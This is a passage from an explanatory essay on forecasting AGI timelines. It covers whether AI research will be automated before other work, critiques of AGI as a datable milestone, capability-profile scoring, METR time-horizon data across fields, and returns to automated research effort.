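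In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett argued that people underrate abilities nearly everyone has, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong. They said most jobs depend on these abilities, which may be harder for AI than mathematics. Their example was Claude playing a Pokémon game. It had seen many guides to the game but took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the example is out of date.

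If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI will displace large numbers of workers before it greatly accelerates science. Dwarkesh Patel described a related possibility on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Once AI can learn on the job as people do, copies spread across the economy could combine their experience, so that one AI in effect learns every job. This could make AI superintelligent quite quickly, even if it never writes a better version of its own software.

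Knowing the order of events doesn't help much in predicting their dates. Erdil and Barnett agree that broad automation will matter most, but their timelines differ by about a factor of three. In the podcast conversation, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years until economic growth exceeds 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years.

Their argument about ability works better for laboratory science than for AI research. Few AI researchers handle toxic materials, so the medical scientist's list of tasks is a poor guide to what AI researchers do. AI research requires managing long projects and using software well, but so do many other desk jobs. This fits Erdil's suspicion that AI will take over both at about the same time.

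The economic argument also concerns where AI creates the most value, which may differ from what it learns to do first. One of the two drew this distinction in reply to a critic of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. AI could fully automate AI research in 2028 and still generate most of its revenue from accounting. Erdil also has a commercial interest in broad automation. He co-founded Mechanize, which the podcast page for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes as a startup dedicated to fully automating work.

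### Objections to the boundary

AI research may depend too much on other fields to have its own timeline. It needs chips, electricity and money, and AI companies get much of that money from customers in other fields. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds feedback from users to these needs. It contrasts a scenario where a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation with the view that AI advances through repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. If the second view is right, AI research can't get very far ahead of everyone else.

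The reply is that these fields can supply AI research without AI having transformed them. A law firm can pay for an AI assistant long before AI is able to replace its lawyers, and AI companies can get some feedback from their own engineers, who use coding agents every day. Chips are a more serious constraint. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, deals with them by dividing the feedback from AI to better AI into three loops:

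- In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training methods.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips.

The software loop can run on the chips that already exist. Better chip designs have to be manufactured before they are useful, and making many more chips requires factories, machinery and power plants. AI research can therefore have an earlier date than chip production, but only if the software loop is strong enough to keep going without new chips. If it stops as early as Erdil and Barnett expect, progress in AI research will soon depend on progress in heavy industry.

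Cotra makes a similar division. She expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for all other fields, with production covering everything from chip factories to power plants. In each, she distinguishes three thresholds:

- At adequacy, AI can make at least some progress with no people at all.
- At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- At supremacy, removing the people would speed progress up.

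She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, and expects it to reach parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would need far less data to learn new skills, including how to control robots. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

Even this boundary is gradual. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, raises the question of how many people, with how much expertise, it would take to sustain a given population of AIs.

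A second objection is that AI research requires general intelligence. Ord emphasises that this research involves much more than programming. Researchers must choose experiments, notice important conceptual problems and invent new kinds of AI system. An AI that could do all of this might also do most other intellectual work, in which case there would be little reason to forecast the two separately.

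One answer, suggested by Ord's comparison with the brilliant student, is that AI could be intelligent enough for a job and still lack the experience, relationships or physical equipment to do it well. Another is that AI could speed up AI research for years by writing code and running experiments while people make the harder decisions, which would require less general ability. But these answers don't work for every field. An AI that can fully replace AI researchers could probably learn a desk job very soon afterwards if the job needs little experience and no outside permission.

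Grouping all other fields together is harder to defend, because a single date for "everything else" has the same problem as a single date for AGI. The group includes both mathematics and nursing, although mathematics has more in common with AI research. Mathematicians can work on computers, software can check many proofs, and no regulator has to approve a theorem. Nurses work with their hands, under strict rules, and often can't tell for days whether they made the right decision. If AI transformed mathematics a year before it fully automated AI research, and nursing 15 years after, the average lag of seven years would be wrong for both.

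A defender of the two-bin view can answer by adding more bins, such as one for desk work that computers can check, one for other desk work and one for physical work. AI research would still deserve its own bin, because progress there could change the dates for all the others, while AI that is better at nursing would do little to speed up AI research.

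## The view that AGI is not a datable event

Splitting other fields into more groups gives a forecaster more dates, but it still assumes that AI reaches human level in each group at some identifiable time. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption for AGI as a whole. They argue that AI's nature and effects will not change suddenly when it crosses some threshold called AGI. In their view, businesses and governments would have no new reason to act if a company announced that it had built AGI.

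### Why there may be nothing to observe

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a contrast with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A working bomb was a sensible milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because its use soon changed the war and world politics. Many people expect AGI to be just as obvious and to have effects just as immediate. The argument against this has four steps:

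1. No level of AI capability has special significance, so there is nothing like an explosion to observe.
2. AI's effects depend on products, laws, training and the way organisations work, as well as on what an AI system can do.
3. When a company releases a system, people have yet to settle most of those other things.
4. Nobody can therefore tell at the time of release whether the system will transform the world, and people could recognise it as AGI only in retrospect.

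The reaction to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 gives the first step some support. Some commentators called o3 a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better version of o3 that can find anything online and run any program. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that commentators disagreed about o3 because they had different kinds of work in mind. The two researchers expect useful automation to reach those kinds of work at very different times.

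They also find a problem with each common type of definition:

- Some definitions refer to AI's impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. These describe the state of the world, so no laboratory test can settle them. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people.
- Others refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers struggle to check this, and AI may transform much of the economy without it.
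- Most refer to performance on tests. Researchers can check this easily, but companies can build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

An AI could also stop meeting a definition based on impact without losing any ability, because people change jobs. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work. As those tasks become cheap, people move to tasks that AI can't do, and AI's share of the value drops to 45%.

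The case against tests is less convincing. A threshold can be arbitrary and still be observable, like the voting age. Cotra's threshold for fully automated AI research is arbitrary by her own account, but a company could find out roughly when it had crossed that threshold. The first step of the argument shows at most that no threshold is special, not that no threshold has a date.

An event can have a date even if people recognise it only in retrospect. Economists usually identify the start of a recession months afterwards, and forecasters still estimate the chance of one next year. But if nobody can identify the date of AGI until later, any government that plans to act when it arrives has a serious problem.

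### The exception for self-improvement

Many people care about the date of AGI because they expect AI to start improving itself soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would speed up progress without limit, since AI research also needs compute, real-world data and new ideas. But they concede in AI Snake Oil that they could be wrong and that the effects might include some sudden changes. They support early warning systems for self-improvement, but point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition.

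Narayanan gave this exception more prominence in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published in edited form as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). "AI as normal technology" is also his and Kapoor's name for their general view that AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but will transform work over decades. Narayanan said this view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He also said that no milestone reached in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

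The two statements are compatible if self-improvement would cause a jump in what AI can do but not in how fast the economy adopts it. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan making the stronger claim that self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns.

The exception makes it reasonable to forecast AI research even if forecasting AGI is not. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument can still ask when AI will be able to improve itself without people, since Narayanan thinks his view might fail there. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with him and Kapoor most on this point. The group expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

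### Reporting a profile of abilities

Another way to avoid a single threshold is to describe what an AI system can do, ability by ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points:

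| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the table is a better guide to the method than to what AI can do now. It shows why the individual scores are more informative than their total. The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and extending that trend would put it at 100 in 2028 or 2029. But the score for storing long-term memories didn't rise at all, so it has no trend to extend.

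Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often use an AI system's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work can reread all of it each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that last for weeks. They think such workarounds can mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

Burnell and colleagues report their ten faculties separately instead of giving an overall total. But they still have to combine the results of many tasks into one score for each faculty, and they note that there are many ways to do this. They also want to test the whole system, including its tools, so the same model could get different profiles depending on the software around it. Good tests are scarce for some faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless call AGI a "milestone" and see the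 profile as a way to measure how far off it is.

A hospital can't use either profile to predict when AI will do the hospital's work. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't claim that their score directly predicts automation, and they leave out physical skills. They also define "Recursive AI", which carries out all of AI research and development without people, separately from AGI, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. Forecasters who have a profile therefore still need a separate forecast of AI research.

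### How a total brings back the weighting problem

Anyone who combines a profile of abilities into one score has to decide how much each ability counts. Hendrycks and his co-authors weight all ten equally, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If someone who cares mostly about desk work gives 20% of the weight each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and splits the last 20% equally among the other six abilities, GPT-5's total is 79%. If another person gives half the weight to the three memory abilities and splits the rest equally among the other seven, the same test results give a total of 48%.

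The total also depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much this matters with a formula called the generalised mean:

total = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for ability i, from 0 to 1, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. At p = 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of all the scores multiplied together.

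Fourati's figures for GPT-5, which start from a slightly different total, are 58% when p is 1, 50% when p is 0.5, 16% when p is 0 and 0% when p is −1. He prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24%. He argues that this is closer to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

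The geometric mean would be zero if any ability scored zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With the scores in the table above, this makes GPT-5's geometric mean about 15%, but replacing its zero for storing memories with 1% would make it about 39%. The published scores are whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1%.

The choice of formula can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that its score for storing memories rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average rises by only three points, so a forecaster using it would see another small step towards AGI. But the geometric mean jumps from about 15% to 54%, which would lead a forecaster to conclude that AI had gone from far away to more than halfway there.

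### When vagueness matters

Ord thinks vague terms can still be useful for planning. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers who see it from below can sensibly plan to rope together before they enter it. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they went in, so the cloud is a much less useful landmark at its edge. Ord thinks AI is already in the mist, and mentions a *Nature* article from February 2026 that argued today's leading systems should count as AGI.

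A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about AI progress has a standard deviation, a common measure of spread, of 10 years. Reasonable readings of "AGI" add a separate spread of three years. If the two are independent, their squares add, and the total spread is:

√(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 years

Vagueness in the definition of AGI widens the forecast by less than half a year. If uncertainty about progress later shrinks to one year while uncertainty from the definition stays at three, the total is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 years, and most of it comes from the definition.

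Real forecasts often span a wide range of dates. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. But the example's three-year allowance for vagueness may be too small. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years. If wording added a spread of 12 years, the example's total would be about 15.6 years. They also find that people with similar training, the same data and the same definition still disagree a great deal, so a better definition would remove only part of the disagreement.

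Mowshowitz points out that a gradual process can have a date by which it has clearly begun. A forecaster can therefore give two dates for the start, the earliest date when a reasonable person could claim the process has started and the date when no reasonable person could deny it. For AI research, the first might be when a company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than half, and the second when doing so would slow it by less than a tenth. If those dates are a year apart, the vagueness about when the process started hardly matters.

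The faster AI improves, the closer together the dates on which it would meet different definitions of AGI. The speed of improvement is part of the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an Asterisk article that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with other AIs at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade.

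The second agreement nearly follows from the definition of strong AGI, because AI that did almost everything better and more cheaply could hardly leave the economy unchanged. But it means Narayanan and Kapoor accept one threshold as important, at least if AI reaches it soon. They don't expect a company to reach it in a lab, because they think building strong AGI requires feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* team gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, but they expect AI to stop being a normal technology gradually, perhaps somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

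A vague forecast fails when its wording could refer to different events. People can plan for an event without a sharp beginning if they all have the same event in mind. The hypothetical dates of 2028 for AI research, 2033 for other desk work and 2045 for physical work are more like dates for three separate events, and a wider range of years wouldn't tell anyone which one to plan for.

Narrower events avoid much of this problem. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. "Substantially" is vague too, but AI companies could agree on a measure and publish it regularly without deciding whether their systems are AGI.

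## Whether abilities in different fields rise together

Separate dates for AI research, desk work and physical work are only useful if they are years apart. The gaps between them depend on how good AI is at each kind of work today and how fast it is improving at each. People often confuse the two, but AI may be very weak in a field and still be improving there as fast as anywhere else, or it may be strong in a field where it has almost stopped improving.

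### Level and rate

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 100 minutes in software and only two minutes in some other field. The gap is a factor of 50, so the shorter horizon has to double about 5.6 times to reach 100 minutes:

time to reach software's present level = doubling time × log₂(gap)

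This takes about 23 months if the horizon in the weaker field doubles every four months, and more than nine years if it doubles every 20 months.

Software won't stand still in the meantime. Suppose its horizon doubles every four months, and that some jobs in both fields require a horizon of 100 minutes while others require 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks. The table shows how much later AI can do each kind of job in the weaker field than in software:

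| Horizon the job requires | Weaker field doubles every 4 months | Weaker field doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 1.9 years later | 9.4 years later |
| 5,000 minutes | 1.9 years later | 16.9 years later |

When only the levels differ, the delay is the same for easy and hard jobs. This fits the single-trajectory view quite well, because the weaker field follows the same path about two years behind. When the rates also differ, the delay grows with the difficulty of the job, so adding a fixed number of years to a forecast for software won't give a forecast for the other field.

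### Evidence for a common factor

The main evidence that abilities rise together comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 of them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI uses the models tested on several to work out which benchmarks are harder. A model gets a higher index score if it does better on the harder ones.

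Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming too, which makes a single number a more reasonable summary of their ability. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17. It also swaps 0.68 and 0.79 in one place, but only the version given here fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

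These correlations are higher than those between people's scores on different mental tests, which average about 0.45 to 0.50 according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024). That doesn't mean AI's abilities are more uniform than a person's, because psychologists usually compare people of similar ages, whereas benchmarks compare models built years apart. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged three to 15 simply because older children are taller and know more words.

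Differences in release date can produce a high correlation between tests. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of two parts, one that depends on its release date and one that is specific to the test. The correlation between two tests then equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from release date. If that share is 73%, the correlation is 0.73, even if scores on the two tests are unrelated among models released on the same day. Epoch AI similarly warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that release dates can raise correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

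A forecaster can't just remove the effect of release dates, because improvement over time is what a forecast is about. But correlation is a poor measure of that improvement. If AI's horizon doubles every four months in one field and every 20 months in another, newer models are better in both, and the rank correlation between the two fields is 1. The high correlations therefore show that newer models tend to be better at everything that benchmarks test, but not that AI improves at the same rate in every field or will reach human level in all of them at the same time.

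Another way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum accounted for about half the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights, so it behaved like a measure of general capability. Epoch AI had to estimate some scores because many models hadn't been run on every benchmark.

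Most of the remaining variation looked like noise. A second component was barely distinguishable from chance, but models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out tasks with many steps, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and hadn't made a similar effort in advanced mathematics, so its models weren't exceptional there.

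Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor:

- In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and then the model improves at everything.
- In a "contingent" world, a model has many unrelated abilities. Developers work on each of them separately because customers want models that can do many things.

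Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. But when no AI company is working on a field, AI still gets better at it in the deep world, while in the contingent world it doesn't improve until somebody pays for the data and training.

Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent explanation. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. Even this isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks may help with another's. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks would qualify.

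Analyses have also found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and one by Ilić that found a single general factor. The blog treats the conflict as a sign that such analyses haven't met the conditions they need, including a wide enough range of tests.

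The single factor looks weaker still when people are added to the comparison. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places models and human groups on one scale but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It therefore tries a version with four separate skills. The single factor's weakness is a serious problem for AGI forecasts in particular, because AGI is defined by comparison with humans. A factor that ranks models well against one another may not help much in predicting when they will match people at each kind of work.

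### METR's comparison of time horizons

To compare rates of improvement across fields, we need a common unit, and most test scores don't have one. Ten points in mathematics and ten points in driving may not be equal amounts of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because the size of a point depends on the assumptions in its model.

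Time horizons avoid some of this by measuring every field in minutes of human work. METR first used them for software and research tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the group then extended the method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks and separate data on Tesla's self-driving software. It assumed that an AI's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer:

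odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

Here h is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. In METR's software tests β was about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides those odds by about 1.8. An AI with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks, and would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

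METR estimated both h and β where it had scores for individual tasks or groups of tasks. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

By early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, which means operating a desktop or website as a person would, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is also about how long it takes to close a 50-fold gap if the horizon doubles every four months.

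The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about once every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task. The horizon for the mathematics contest in the study doubled about every three months, almost seven times as fast.

METR found that AI's abilities grew exponentially or faster in every field it could measure, which is good evidence against the idea that AI was improving only at programming. But the study gives an example of each column in the table of delays. AI's ability at computer use was lower but improved at a similar rate, while its ability at self-driving improved much more slowly.

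The data are rough. Many benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR had to estimate it. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For a set of programming problems, he estimated from memory how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. The self-driving figures came from surveys and tracking apps. Drivers may have used the software only where they expected it to work, and METR thinks Waymo's self-driving software was probably far ahead of Tesla's. The 20-month figure may therefore describe Tesla's software better than self-driving in general.

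In some fields, how long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as those about short ones, so METR decided that a time horizon wasn't a meaningful measure for video questions. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of finding information in long texts, which AI can do quickly although reading them would take most people days.

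The larger problem is the fields the study left out. METR notes that the benchmarks test almost none of the key skills for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR had hardly any data on fields where AI's horizon was short, so it couldn't say whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

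### What has changed since 2025

AI agents have become much better at using computers since METR's study. According to Stark Insider (2026), whose figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, their success rate on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, rose from 12% to about 66%. People score about 72%. If every task took the median human time of about 112 seconds, the agents' scores would convert under METR's formula to horizons of 11 seconds and four minutes, an increase of more than four doublings.

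Someone who expected a fixed delay would predict this. But it is a single case, and OSWorld's tasks are so short that even a perfect score wouldn't show whether AI could do a whole day's office work on a computer.

Progress in the leading field, software, has also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that models' time horizon on software and research tasks has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents an updated METR test suite with much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If other fields haven't sped up as much, the gap between them and software is widening.

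The new suite also includes work that requires judgment, and models did much worse on it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such work, but not how fast they are improving, because METR hasn't yet tested several generations of models on the same tasks.

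### Unevenness within a single field

AI abilities can vary as much within a field as between fields. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that the best models beat the average human expert on ChemBench, which has more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but still struggle with some basic tasks. Leading models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published astrophysics papers. AI agents correctly answered 33% of questions that required analysing satellite data about the Earth, and their code failed 58% of the time.

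Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but the contrast is still useful. Answering a chemistry exam question and reproducing an astrophysics research paper are both "science", and giving a single date for AI in science would mean ignoring how different they are.

AI research is just as uneven. OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for three kinds of task: monitoring the training of a model, launching that training, and writing the code that runs finished models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* report others from the same release. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure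 are broader categories than the rest and may overlap with them:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

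OpenAI's researchers also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some working on the first stage said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one of them doubted that the human advantage would last long.

The release also reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With METR's usual value of β, each gain corresponds to about two doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every three to four months. That is close to the rate on METR's own tests.

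The horizon itself is much shorter, though. A 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks implies a horizon of about two and a half hours, compared with about a working week on METR's suite. Part of the difference comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its times are closer to those of a new employee or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project well. An OpenAI researcher might need far less than a week for a task that METR times at a week.

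*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data and a similar release from Google. Naam calculates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An estimate based on benchmarks is 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI. He also finds that the horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied.

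Naam's figures are hard to reconcile with the rapid gains on longer tasks unless the two success rates measure different things. An 80% standard is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. If 15% of requests were so unclear that nobody could complete them, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. OpenAI also warns that some of its reported improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Naam makes a strong case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, but a weaker one that AI is also improving more slowly at real work.

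### Mathematics as a test

AI has improved at mathematics about as fast as at anything else it does. If AI research and all other fields belonged in separate groups, mathematics should instead have advanced with the other fields.

In late 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original math problems written by experts. The best model at the time solved about 2% of them. A little over a month later, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved 25%. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least."

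Epoch AI added an even harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets because Epoch AI corrected the test after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections could hardly explain such a large rise.

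Research problems, unlike benchmark problems, don't have known answers. By August 2026, OpenAI had announced new results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. The collection as a whole has not been independently verified, and even a correct proof may be of little interest to mathematicians.

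AI was producing what may be new mathematics while OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of two- to four-hour tasks in AI research. Very fast progress in another field therefore doesn't require full automation of AI research. A forecaster who grouped mathematics with nursing would have been badly wrong about progress in mathematics.

Mathematics doesn't show that abilities in every field will rise together, either. It shares many of AI research's advantages, and an AI can easily attempt the same problem thousands of times. AI companies have also worked hard on it. The earlier Claude models were strong at coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that even in mathematics, progress didn't come automatically from progress elsewhere.

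### Whether results can be checked

How easily results can be checked may be a better dividing line than the one between AI research and other fields, because current training relies so much on automatic checks. Mathematics and much of programming would be on the easily checked side, and choosing a research direction, managing people and judging a philosophical argument would be on the other. AI research would fall on both sides, since it involves both programming and choosing research directions.

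How easily work can be checked explains only part of the evidence. AI's success rate is 25% at writing code for OpenAI's serving systems, which engineers can test, but 69% at communication, which is largely a matter of opinion. Reproducing a published paper has a known result to aim for, yet AI scored below 20%. Board and card games have clear winners, but METR notes that computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker only between 2017 and 2019.

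These examples are less damaging if easy checking mostly affects how fast AI improves at a task, and has much less effect on how good it is at any given moment. A computer can score OSWorld automatically, and AI was very bad at it at first but then improved quickly. Success in self-driving is also easy to recognise, but each attempt on a real road takes time and a failure can kill someone, so the time and danger involved in an attempt may matter as much as how hard it is to check. Commercial attention also matters, as Paleka's account of neglected fields would predict.

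Nobody has yet measured the rate of progress well in a field where results are hard to check. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through training. People may also choose to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Epoch AI's common factor comes from tests of this kind, so it mostly describes how abilities rise together on tasks that a computer can score.

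The same bias affects METR's estimate of how much AI development has sped up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the speedup at 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR warned the underlying index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks.

METR's new judgment tasks could begin to fill this gap if METR gives them to each new generation of models. If the share of AI-designed tests that its staff find useful rises from zero to half within two years, judgment would look like computer use, a weak area that improves as the others do, but later. If the share stays close to zero while the horizon for software grows from a week to several years, forecasters will need a separate, much slower timeline for judgment, including the judgment that AI research requires.

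## Whether automated AI research would speed up AI in every field

AI's judgment may be improving slowly now but could improve quickly later if AI systems take over AI research. Forecasters who expect this think that automating AI research would speed up AI progress, and that the faster progress would extend to abilities outside AI research. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, automated researchers might make coding agents a hundred times cheaper to run without making AI any better at nursing.

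### Returns to research effort

Software efficiency doubles when better algorithms let a company train and run an equally good AI with half the compute. How quickly automated research would speed up depends on how much work each doubling takes. Forecasters often summarise this with a number called r:

r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort means all the research done so far. If r is 1, doubling that total doubles software efficiency. If r is 0.5, the total has to double twice to double efficiency, because good ideas have become harder to find.

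Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. The time between doublings then changes as follows:

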